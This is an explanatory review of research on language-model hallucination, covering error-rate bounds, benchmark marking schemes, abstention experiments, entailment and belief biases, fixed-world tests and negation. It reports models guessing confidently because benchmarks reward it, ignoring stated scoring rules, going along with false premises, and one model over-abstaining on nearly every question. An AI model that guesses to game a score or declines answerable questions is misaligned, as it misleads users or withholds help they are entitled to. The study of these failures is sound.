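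To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues consider all models of a given design and take the lowest misclassification rate that any of them can reach, which they call opt. If opt is high, every model of that design must make many errors. For questions with *C* options, exactly one of which is right, and no option to abstain, they prove that

error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/*C*) × opt.

One example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two words before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model makes the same predictions for each. With two options and an opt of one half, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. A model that can look back to the first word can distinguish the prompts.

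The multiple-choice bound applies to deduction when the question is whether a conclusion follows, yes or no. The general inequality is useless there, because one valid answer and one error make |*V*|/|*E*| equal to 1. With two options, the multiple-choice bound becomes error rate ≥ opt. This is correct but not very informative until someone calculates opt for a modern model, which is much harder than for a trigram model.

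Long multiplication is probably more like counting letters than recalling birthdays. A model that must give the product immediately may be unable to carry out the method, but may succeed if it can write down the intermediate steps. This is an inference from the DeepSeek example, and the theorems don't establish it.

Some problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. The 2025 paper's example is decrypting a message without the key. If no efficient program can tell the right decryption from a wrong one, a language model can't either, so *m* is high and the bound applies. "I don't know" would be a valid reply here too.

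Ordinary arithmetic isn't hard in this sense. The school method multiplies two 20-digit numbers with 400 one-digit multiplications and some additions, which any computer can do almost instantly. In deduction, a program can quickly check a proof that spells out every step, but finding out whether a conclusion follows can take much longer. A puzzle with 5 statements that may each be true or false has 32 cases to check, while one with 50 has about 10¹⁵. Clever methods avoid most of these cases in practice, but no known method is fast on every such puzzle. Computational hardness may therefore explain some failures on very large logic problems, but not a multiplication error or a mistake in a three-line argument.

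### Why marking schemes reward guessing

The bounds apply to a model that has only been pretrained. Developers could then train it to abstain when it is unsure, so the bounds alone do not explain why hallucinations persist. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to benchmarks that give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer.

Suppose a model is 60% confident in an answer that earns 1 point if it is right. Under this marking, a guess earns 0.6 points on average. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and the model should abstain. In general, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* when errors cost *L* points. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 1 therefore matches a confidence threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 matches 75%, and a penalty of 9 matches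 90%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average score if errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
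| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from its abstentions rather than from knowing less.

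Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. For GPT-5, this lowered accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer lost 1 point. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a useful fix. The result doesn't establish that benchmarks cause current models to guess. Testing that would require training models under different marking schemes.

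### Do models follow a stated scoring rule?

The remedy works only if models follow the rule they are given. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with different thresholds in the prompt. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, the score they would have received for abstaining on every question.

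Models can also abstain more often without following the rule, as Moon (2026) found with small open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The main test used 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a threshold of 75% in the prompt, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the figure rose to 91%. The threshold itself made little difference. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it.

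A model that follows the rule shouldn't decline a question at a 50% threshold and then answer it at 90%, unless the stated threshold changes its confidence. One of the 12 versions made such inconsistent choices on 40% of the questions, though the average was 13.5%.

To test whether poor estimates of their own accuracy explain these models' behavior, Moon gave them the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to decide whether to abstain on their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points.

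Moon then used a separate program, instead of the model, to decide which answers to withhold. The program estimated the probability that each answer was right, using the model's own judgement corrected against questions with known answers, and withheld any answer below the threshold. At a 50% threshold, it let through 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right, and scored better than the "I abstain" line. But the correction didn't carry over reliably to other questions. When Moon fitted it on one trivia set and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the result at a 75% threshold was worse than abstaining every time.

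Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, studied the effects of announcing rewards in the prompt. In one experiment, they told GPT-5 mini that it would earn 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 point for a wrong one and earn 0.4 for "I don't know". They then changed one of these values at a time. The second column gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know", and the last column gives the number of questions that the model could answer correctly when pressed.

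| Right / wrong / "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Wrong, among answers given | Correct answers the model still gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 90.0% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 90.6% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never | 28.5% | 67.7% |

Multiplying the penalty for errors by 100 had almost no effect on GPT-5 mini. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 did reduce errors, but the model still answered many questions, even though a correct answer earned 39 points less than "I don't know".

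The full method of Zong and colleagues also asks the model to state its confidence and gives it five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this method, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% and got 43% of those wrong. Simply telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain can make it decline too many questions. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of them when given that instruction.

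The size of the reward for abstaining had a large effect on GPT-5 mini and almost none on Moon's models. Moon suggests that rewarding abstention at all matters more than the size of the reward. Moon also changed the reward much less, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, while Zong and colleagues multiplied it by 100. All of these experiments used short factual questions, so it is unclear whether a stated penalty would stop a model from giving a doubtful multiplication result or proof.

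### Proofs that no model can be free of errors

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli published a broader theorem in 2024, which Karpowicz explains in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025). They imagine a truth function that gives the correct answer to every question, and count any mismatch between it and a model's answers as a hallucination. They assume that a computer could calculate both the function and the model. Since no model can learn every function a computer can calculate, they conclude that every model must hallucinate.

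The diagonal argument is a standard way to prove a result like this. We number all possible questions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and number the successive versions of a model during training the same way. We then define a truth function whose answer to question 1 differs from version 1's answer, whose answer to question 2 differs from version 2's, and so on. A computer can calculate this function by running each version and changing its answer. However long the training goes on, no version agrees with the function on every question.

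The weak point is that this truth function is constructed specifically so that the model gets it wrong. The theorem shows that for every model there is *some* truth function it fails to match, but not that every model fails to match a particular one people care about, such as multiplication. The school method of multiplication gives the right product for any two whole numbers if the computer has enough time and memory, and the theorem doesn't contradict this.

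A stronger result for deduction dates from 1936, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no program can decide, for every argument in first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether the conclusion follows. According to Karpowicz, a 2024 paper by Banerjee and colleagues uses related results by Gödel and Turing to argue that language models can't detect all their own hallucinations. But a program can avoid making a false claim by stopping its search after an hour and reporting that it has found no answer.

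Karpowicz's own theorem concerns how a language model combines information from its parts, which are idealised as bidders in an auction. Karpowicz proves that when the parts compete over a fact they share, no method of combination can have all four of these desirable properties: the parts report their information truthfully, the combined answer is no more confident than that information justifies, every relevant part contributes, and the answer is the best that the available information allows.

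Two related proofs replace the auction, one with combined forecasts and the other with the arithmetic inside a transformer, the usual design of language models. A transformer adds up scores from its parts before turning them into probabilities. Suppose two parts each favour "yes" over "no" with 80% confidence, which is odds of 4 to 1. Adding their scores multiplies the odds, giving 16 to 1, or 94%. That is reasonable if the parts have independent evidence and both answers were equally likely to begin with, but if both parts rely on the same fact, the model has counted it twice.

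Karpowicz calls this excess confidence hallucination and makes clear that the answer may still be true. Karpowicz also writes that the results do not prove that every model or every query must fail. The title "Impossibility of hallucination control" is therefore stronger than the theorems justify, at least for readers who take hallucination to mean a false or unsupported claim.

### Abstention, tools and frequency

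OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the research by Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find. The argument doesn't refute Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli under their own definition, which counts every mismatch with the truth function as a hallucination, including "I don't know" when an answer exists. Few users would call that response a hallucination, and it isn't one under the definitions compared earlier.

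A model can also use tools. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, but it declines to write a biography. The system would make a poor chatbot, but it disproves the claim that every possible system must hallucinate.

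Tools can prevent only some of a real chatbot's errors. A calculator multiplies correctly, but the model must still enter the right numbers, and in Olivia's contest problem it would enter point values it had made up. Kalai and colleagues add that a web search won't correct a miscounted letter, and that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

The inevitability theorem also does not show how often errors happen. A model that was wrong only about questions longer than a million characters would be wrong about infinitely many questions, but almost no user would notice. Karpowicz cites Suzuki and colleagues (2025), who show that hallucinations can become statistically negligible if the training data are good and plentiful enough. The bounds by Kalai and colleagues do give a rate, but only for a calibrated model that has had no further training.

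### Why a proof cannot identify a trigger

Even a bound on the error rate applies only to the average over all the questions people ask. Suppose the theory guarantees that a model gets at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The same bound could hold if the model got every question about obscure people wrong and every question about famous people right, or if its errors depended partly on how people phrased the question.

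The theory gives a reason to expect errors when information is missing from the training text or when a task needs steps that the model can't carry out. The inequalities have no term for wording, so they give no reason to expect more errors from "Which of these is not a mammal?" than from "Which of these is a reptile?" Asher and Bhar's proof about negation is more specific, but it depends on assumptions about how models represent "not".

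Kalai and colleagues come closest to describing a trigger when they discuss prompts that differ from the training text. They suggest that a model may incorrectly answer "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" if it has rarely seen such a question, but they offer no theorem for this case. Only a test with matched pairs of prompts could show whether the wording causes the error.

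## Experiments on inference

In an entailment test, a model reads a premise, such as "Lyon defeated Metz", and a possible conclusion, such as "Lyon played Metz", and has to say whether the conclusion follows. Here it does, because a team must play another to defeat it, but the reverse doesn't hold, because a team can play and not win. One-way pairs like this are harder than paraphrases, because the two sentences are equally similar in either order but the conclusion follows in only one.

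In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) used such pairs to look for the causes of false "yes" answers. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, none of which is a reasoning model, on 1,784 pairs. Half of the pairs were true entailments. After four worked examples, the model chose "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", and both "neutral" and "contradiction" counted as "no".

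### Conclusions the model already labels true

McKenna and colleagues suspected that a model tends to answer "yes" when its training text contained the conclusion, regardless of the premise. They call this attestation bias. Since they couldn't search the training text, they asked each model whether the conclusion on its own was true, false or unknown, and took "true" as a sign that the conclusion had appeared in that text.

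The researchers then replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, so that "entailment" became the wrong answer. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the conclusions it had labelled true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its rates only to 39.0% and 17.6%.

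A manual check found that 9.6% of the pairs with random premises were true entailments by accident, and another 3.8% were undecidable. If the accidental entailments were spread evenly across both groups and GPT-3.5 affirmed them all, its real error rates would be about 35% and 10%, and the ratio would be higher than reported. But they may have been concentrated among the conclusions GPT-3.5 had labelled true, because a vague conclusion, such as that a drug is useful against infections, follows from many premises and is also likely to be true. If all of them were in that group, and it made up half of the conclusions, the rates would be about 27% and 19%, which is still a bias but a much smaller one.

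A different edit avoids this problem by keeping the logic and changing the names. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds for "location X" and "food Y", or for Helsinki and Granny Smith apples. Because half of the pairs were entailments, the published scores also show how many of the non-entailments GPT-3.5 affirmed:

| Names in the pair | True entailments affirmed | Non-entailments affirmed |
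|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3% | 56% |
| Placeholders such as "location X" | 75.7% | 41% |
| Real but rarely mentioned names | 66.5% | 35% |
| Real and often mentioned names | 55.3% | 25% |

GPT-3.5 answered "yes" less often in both columns once the names changed, so the original names had pushed it towards "yes" whether or not the entailment held. LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B also affirmed fewer true entailments with new names. McKenna and colleagues conclude that names work like an index to memorised statements.

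Word frequency had a similar effect. Specific words often entail general ones, as "sprint" entails "run", and are usually rarer. A model can therefore often guess right by answering "yes" whenever the premise has the rarer verb phrase. McKenna and colleagues estimated frequencies from Google's word counts for books and left out pairs with similar frequencies. With random premises and placeholder names, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to affirm a false entailment when the premise had the rarer phrase. Accidental entailments may inflate these ratios too, since a common, general phrase such as "contains" follows from more premises than a rare, specific one.

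Attestation bias had a large effect on scores. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where the bias gives the right answer, such as "Google bought YouTube, so Google owns YouTube". It scored 10.8 on pairs where the bias gives the wrong answer, such as "Google owns YouTube, so Google bought YouTube". In a smaller check, GPT-4 also did worse on pairs where the bias gives the wrong answer.

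In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Without worked examples, both models scored above 80 when the bias helped and almost 0 when it didn't. One of their examples is "If lions are fed on hay, then lions eat hay", which is a sound inference to a false conclusion. They reduced the gap by having the model replace the names to make the premise true, then averaging its answers over about ten such versions. Llama 3's score rose to 24 on the pairs where the bias didn't help, but fell from 81 to 70 on those where it did.

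McKenna and colleagues trace both biases to pretraining, because LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B had no other training. That is a fair inference about where the biases start, but later training might still remove them. In both studies the model had to give its answer before any explanation, so the results provide little evidence about reasoning models.

### From a wrong entailment to a hallucination

McKenna and colleagues define hallucination as incorrect or inappropriate information presented as fact. A wrong "entailment" answer fits this definition because it states a relation between two sentences that doesn't hold. But the conclusion may still be true. George Bush is a politician from Texas whether or not the premise supports it, and a user who only wanted to know about Bush would get a correct answer.

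The error matters when the answer has to come from a particular document. Suppose an employee asks a model whether unused holiday carries over to the next year. The company's rulebook doesn't mention this, but many rulebooks in the training text allow it. If the model replies that the company's rulebook does too, it has produced an extrinsic hallucination, and the employee may lose the holiday.

The experiments varied how familiar the conclusion was and how common its words were. The results support the claim that models are more likely to find support where there is none when the conclusion is familiar. They don't show that inference triggers hallucination, because every question required an inference and there was no base rate from questions that didn't.

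### Believable conclusions

A related bias appears in syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion about groups from two premises. "All things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore cars have engines" is invalid, because cars could need oil for some other reason. People often accept such invalid arguments when the conclusion is true, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested models on 1,280 syllogisms in which the same logical forms appear with true and false conclusions. "All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; therefore some dogs are canines" has the same form as "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats". Both are valid, so a model that attends only to form should accept both. If *A* is a model's accuracy on each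 group, the size of the bias is

½[(*A*(valid, true) − *A*(valid, false)) + (*A*(invalid, false) − *A*(invalid, true))],

where "true" and "false" describe the conclusion. For Qwen2.5-32B answering directly, this is ½[(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)], or about 35 percentage points. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the bias fell to about 10 points. For Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, it fell from 21 points to under 2.

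Written reasoning doesn't always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes replies of up to 512 tokens in which the model writes steps that look logical but ends by defending the believable answer, although the prompt told it to ignore plausibility.

The most accurate models show almost no belief bias on simple syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) compared models' accuracy on items where logic and believability agree with their accuracy where the two conflict. The difference was below 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6. It was 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 28 for Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, a reasoning model.

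The two large figures are misleading. Poddar and colleagues included many syllogisms with nonsense words, such as "All blargs are zimons", and counted their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, most of the items where logic and believability conflict are valid. A model that rejected every syllogism, regardless of believability, would score 78% where logic and believability agree and 26% where they conflict, an apparent bias of 52 points. Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking accepted only 43% of the valid syllogisms and almost none of the invalid ones. Those acceptance rates alone would produce a difference of about 30 points, slightly more than the 28 it showed. For Llama 3.2 3B, the same calculation accounts for about 43 of the 47 points.

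The measure used by Bertolazzi and colleagues doesn't have this flaw, since a model that rejects everything scores zero on it. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a research competition on this bias, used 960 syllogisms balanced across the four groups (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026). But according to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), the competition's measure also includes the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid items, so a model that rejects everything would again appear to show an effect of content.

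*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classes this kind of bias as a fundamental failure rooted in how models are designed and trained. That is hard to accept for simple syllogisms, given the results for Gemini 2.5 and the other top models. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), GPT-5 correctly judged 255 of 256 syllogisms written in ordinary words, but its explanation was wrong for 16 of those 255, which a test of final answers would miss.

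*DERELAB* (2026) tested how recent models revise a conclusion when new evidence conflicts with it, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. GPT-5.1 showed it strongly with default rules, which hold unless there is an exception (birds fly, but penguins don't). This isn't strict deduction, so the finding doesn't contradict the good results on syllogisms.

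### Worlds in which every fact is fixed

People judge whether one everyday sentence entails another, and they sometimes disagree. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids this disagreement with tests that apply the reference-world definition to settings with fixed facts and rules. Its hallucination rates are simply error rates on these tests.

The gridworlds are small game maps with 839 questions about rooms, keys and doors. Some maps have rivers that carry objects or floods that rise by one row at each step. The chess test has 350 questions on positions taken from real puzzles and changed by random legal moves. A program computes the answers to the gridworld and chess questions. The terminal test has 529 questions about long logs of commands that GPT-4o-mini ran on a Linux computer. GPT-4o-mini was chosen because it makes many mistakes. GPT-5.4 wrote the terminal questions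 and their answers from the logs and recorded file changes, so these answers are less certain than the computed ones.

The table gives error rates for two of the stronger models, each with a medium amount of thinking. Both are older than the models that rejected all of Yang and Wang's impossible engineering problems.

| Type of question | GPT-5.5: grid | GPT-5.5: chess | GPT-5.5: terminal | Opus 4.6: grid | Opus 4.6: chess | Opus 4.6: terminal |
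|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is visible now | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| What happened earlier | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 10.2% |
| Causes and consequences | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 25.2% | 48.0% | 10.4% |
| Whether the evidence settles it | 0.1% | – | 23.1% | 3.4% | – | 39.4% |

GPT-5.5 makes almost no errors when it only has to read off what is visible. The chess questions in that row require more than reading. For example, they ask whether another piece defends a pawn. The answers are yes or no, so the older GPT-4o's 51% error rate is no better than guessing.

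Models can still answer memory questions incorrectly when an outdated description remains in their context. In one gridworld, a notice lists where objects were at the start, and a river then moves them. After nine steps, GPT-5.5 got 22.9% of the questions wrong, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended thinking got none wrong. Liu and colleagues report that models tend to repeat the positions in the notice instead of working out the new ones.

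Questions about consequences have the highest error rates in the gridworlds, but the average combines different problems. On a level that asks which squares a rising flood will leave passable, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 made no errors, while OpenAI's o3 was wrong 43.3% of the time. With a chain of gates, Opus 4.6 was wrong 42.0% of the time when a notice correctly stated the rule for the gates, and 28.4% when there was no notice. Two of these levels have the same layout but opposite rules, and some versions don't state the rule, so errors there may come from missing information as much as from a failure to predict.

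The hardest questions in the terminal test are about whether the log contains enough information to decide a claim. Liu and colleagues describe the errors as a failure to say "cannot determine", but in both of their printed examples the right answer is that the log contradicts the claim. In one, a script loads training data and saves a model without training it, and the question is whether the saved model learned from the data. The category therefore also tests whether a language model can detect a contradiction.

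More thinking had different effects in the three settings. In chess, it cut GPT-5.5's error rate from 48.3% to 0.3%. In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5's error rate was 4.8% both with no thinking and with a high amount, while Sonnet 4.6's error rate on questions about consequences rose from 19.7% without thinking to 27.1% with the maximum amount. In the terminal test, Sonnet 4.6's error rate fell steadily from 20.8% to 13.8%. GPT-5.5's fell from 13.6% to 3.4% with a high amount, though on questions about whether something could be determined from the log, it did slightly worse with low and medium amounts than with none.

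Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent intermediate states in the gridworlds, but they didn't test this. Outside the gridworlds, part of the benefit of reasoning may come from having more tokens to work with. By default, models had 256 tokens for an answer and about 16,000 more if they could think first. 256 tokens is very little for tracking a chess game over dozens of moves.

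### What edited premises can and cannot show

The chess test in *HalluWorld* allows a nearly matched comparison between prompts with and without a false description of the board. Some prompts included a correct picture of the board and a FEN, a line of text that records the position, with two pieces swapped. GPT-5.5's error rate was 4.0% with the false FEN and 0.3% with no FEN. On questions about consequences, the rates were 9% and 1%. Adding the FEN evidently increased errors, but a test with a correct FEN would be needed to show how much of the increase was due to the swapped pieces.

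Edits to everyday sentences are harder to interpret. Changing "India exports rice" to "Helsinki exports Granny Smith" makes the statement less familiar, but also odd and probably false, and any of these changes could have made GPT-3.5 answer "yes" less often. The error rates also don't carry over to ordinary use. Half of the pairs in the entailment test were non-entailments, many of them worded much like entailments, and few documents contain so many misleading pairs.

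To test inference, a researcher could keep the question and its answer fixed and change only how directly the text supports the answer. The question could be whether two teams played, with one match report reading "Lyon played Metz" and another "Lyon defeated Metz". Two more reports would leave the question open. One would state that nobody knows whether the match took place, and the other would state only that Lyon challenged Metz to a match. Invented team names would prevent the model from relying on memory. If models made more false claims when given the report of the challenge than when given the report that states the uncertainty, that would be evidence that the need for inference leads to hallucination.

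## Experiments on negation and other features of wording

Adding or removing negation takes a single word, which makes it look easier to test than inference, but that word usually changes the right answer. Much of the disagreement about negation comes from how each experiment deals with this change.

### Four tasks with "not"

Most early work on negation tested models on classification or filling in blanks. Varshney, Raj and colleagues (2024) studied the text that models generate in *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation*. They tested LLaMA-2-chat, Vicuna-v1.5 and Orca-2, three open-weight models from 2023 with 13 billion parameters each, on four tasks.

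In false premise completion, the model continues a sentence such as "Saturn is not the second largest planet in our solar system because". Only Jupiter is larger, so the model should correct the sentence. LLaMA-2 instead explained that Saturn is the sixth largest. In constrained fact generation, the model writes one fact from a list of keywords that includes "not", for example "The African Renaissance Monument, Senegal, tallest statue, not". Joining the keywords gives a false sentence, because the monument is the tallest statue in Africa, but the model could truthfully write that it isn't the tallest in the world. In the multiple-choice task, the model answers questions such as which of five countries have not hosted the Winter Olympics. In fact generation, the model writes five true statements about a famous person, each containing a negation. Varshney and colleagues also asked for five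 statements that didn't need to contain a negation.

| Error rate | LLaMA-2 | Vicuna | Orca-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise completion (wholly or partly wrong) | 53% | 78% | 60% |
| Constrained fact generation | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| Multiple choice (share of options misjudged) | 38% | 46% | 26% |
| Fact generation with negation | 59% | 72% | 60% |
| Fact generation without negation | 26% | 26% | 42% |

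GPT-4 also got 60% of the keyword facts wrong, writing for example that the atomic number of oxygen is not 8. On the multiple-choice task, Vicuna did hardly better than a program that always selected all five options, which would misjudge 49% of them.

The keyword and multiple-choice tasks have no version without negation, so they have no base rate, but the false premise task has one. When Varshney and colleagues removed the "not", LLaMA-2 completed nearly all the sentences correctly. But removing the "not" also made the premise true, and either change could explain the improvement. Separating them would require testing true sentences with a negation, such as "Australia did not win the 2011 cricket world cup because", and false ones without, such as "Australia won the 2011 cricket world cup because". Varshney and colleagues wrote both of these sentences but used them as worked examples for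 the model rather than as test questions. They attributed the errors to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what the user assumes, and a sycophantic model should accept a false premise whether or not it contains "not".

Fact generation gives better evidence. The error rate rose by 33 percentage points for LLaMA-2, 46 for Vicuna and 18 for Orca-2 when each statement had to contain a negation. But negative facts are also harder to supply. A model asked for any five facts about the cricketer Virat Kohli can produce the ones that appeared most often in its training data. For an interesting negative fact, it needs information that something never happened, which people seldom write down. LLaMA-2 wrote that Kohli had never scored a double century in Test cricket, although he has. That error may have come from wrong information about cricket rather than from mishandling the word "never".

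Varshney and colleagues also tested several ways to reduce LLaMA-2's false premise errors. Warning the model that the prompt could be misleading helped, as did giving it worked examples and asking it to correct its own answer. Providing web search results increased the errors. For example, LLaMA-2 rejected the claim that the Sun does not emit light when it had no search results, but when given them it said that the Sun is an ordinary star and can't produce light on its own.

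They then tested the same remedies on the true sentences, which many studies of remedies leave out. The search results did no harm, but all the other remedies caused new errors. After a warning, LLaMA-2 claimed that ice is denser than water, and after a warning with worked examples, it denied that snakes are reptiles. The best compromise was a warning combined with examples, some with negation and some without.

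### Answers that cannot be true

Asher and Bhar take a theoretical approach, defining a strong hallucination as an answer that would be unreasonable in every possible world. An example is the claim that a light is both on and not on, which no arrangement of the facts could make true. Saying that Saturn is the sixth largest planet is an ordinary error, since the planets could have had other sizes.

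Their main example comes from Llama-2-7B. They gave it the premise "A young girl rides her bike" and the conclusion "This little girl is riding her bike", and first asked whether the conclusion can be true if the premise is true, and whether it can be false if the premise is true. They instructed the model to reply "entailment" if its answers were yes and no, in that order. It answered yes and no but then replied "neutral", which contradicts those answers whether or not they were correct.

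Asher and Bhar trace such errors to the way a language model handles logical words. A transformer builds its representation of a text by adding weighted contributions from all the tokens, and "not" is one more token in the sum. In logic, "not" operates on a whole statement, so if *A* has probability 0.8, not-*A* must have probability 0.2.

They also offer a proof. For any statement *A*, a coherent set of beliefs satisfies

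*P*(*A*) + *P*(not-*A*) = 1.

A language model spreads its probability over all possible texts, including ones that are neither *A* nor not-*A*. If those other texts have any probability, the model's probabilities for *A* and not-*A* add up to less than 1. In a coherent set of beliefs they would add up to exactly 1, so Asher and Bhar conclude that the model must strongly hallucinate.

The proof treats the probability that a model *writes* a sentence as its degree of belief that the sentence is *true*, and this step is weak. Suppose a model writes "Paris is the capital of France" half the time and "Hello" the other half. Its probabilities for the first sentence and its negation add up to 0.5, so by this proof it strongly hallucinates, yet it never writes anything false. The proof correctly shows that a model's text probabilities aren't probabilities of truth, but not that the model's sentences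 contradict each other.

A proof by Asher and Bhar has a similar problem. They argue that a model will eventually make a logical error if its chain of reasoning is long enough, because each step has a probability below 1 and the product of these probabilities keeps shrinking. But the product also shrinks when there are many valid ways to phrase each step. The conclusion depends on the probability of an invalid step, and the proof gives no positive lower bound for it.

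Asher and Bhar's remedy doesn't depend on the proof. The model computes probabilities only for the positive sentence, and a separate step outside the model applies the negation. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with Paris at a probability of 0.8, Toulouse at 0.15 and Marseille at 0.05. For "The capital of France is not", the method subtracts each probability from 1, which gives Paris 0.2, Toulouse 0.85 and Marseille 0.95, so Marseille ranks first and Paris last.

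They tested this on two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks in text. On a set of 2,926 prompts, RoBERTa gave the same word with and without "not" 1,038 times. One such completion, from a smaller set, was that a teacher is "not most likely teaching at a school". The method necessarily reduced the count to zero because it reverses the order of the model's top five words. A more informative result is that almost all the new completions made sense, with 6 exceptions for RoBERTa and 162 for BERT.

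The method also raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on entailment questions with negated sentences, from 71% to 80% on one set and from 43% to 72% on another. In the second set, Llama without the method got about 12% right when the premise was negated, below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. These gains required people to mark which part of each premise the "not" applied to. In "A man with blue shoes was not sleeping", it applies to the sleeping, not the shoes. Asher and Bhar used tasks with short answers and left longer text for later work.

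### Judging sentences that contain "not"

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, had models judge whether a text written by someone else contained a hallucination, rather than answer questions. The results therefore concern how well a model detects false statements with "not" in them, and a model could be poor at this without producing such statements more often itself.

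Seo and colleagues built 1,950 pairs from three existing test sets. GPT-4o inserted one "not" into each text so that a true text became false or a false one true. Three more runs of GPT-4o checked each pair, and the researchers then read all of them and corrected 27. On the question-answering part, accuracy changed as follows:

| | Original text | With "not" added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48.3% | 49.5% |
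| Llama-3-8B | 76.5% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3% | 27.8% |

Half of these texts contain a hallucination, so guessing gives 50%. Llama-2-7B was already at about chance on the original texts, so it had no accuracy above chance to lose. Llama-3-8B fell from fairly good to slightly better than chance. Qwen3-4B's 27.8% is so far below chance that something other than missed negations may be involved, such as replies in the wrong format. Llama-3-8B scored only 2% on the original texts when it was given no worked examples showing how to reply.

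The four models called most of the texts with "not" added hallucinations, so their errors were mostly false alarms. Across question-answering, dialogue and summary texts, they correctly flagged 82% of the hallucinated ones but accepted only 14% of the faithful ones. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that the models ignored the "not", because they would then have kept their earlier verdicts.

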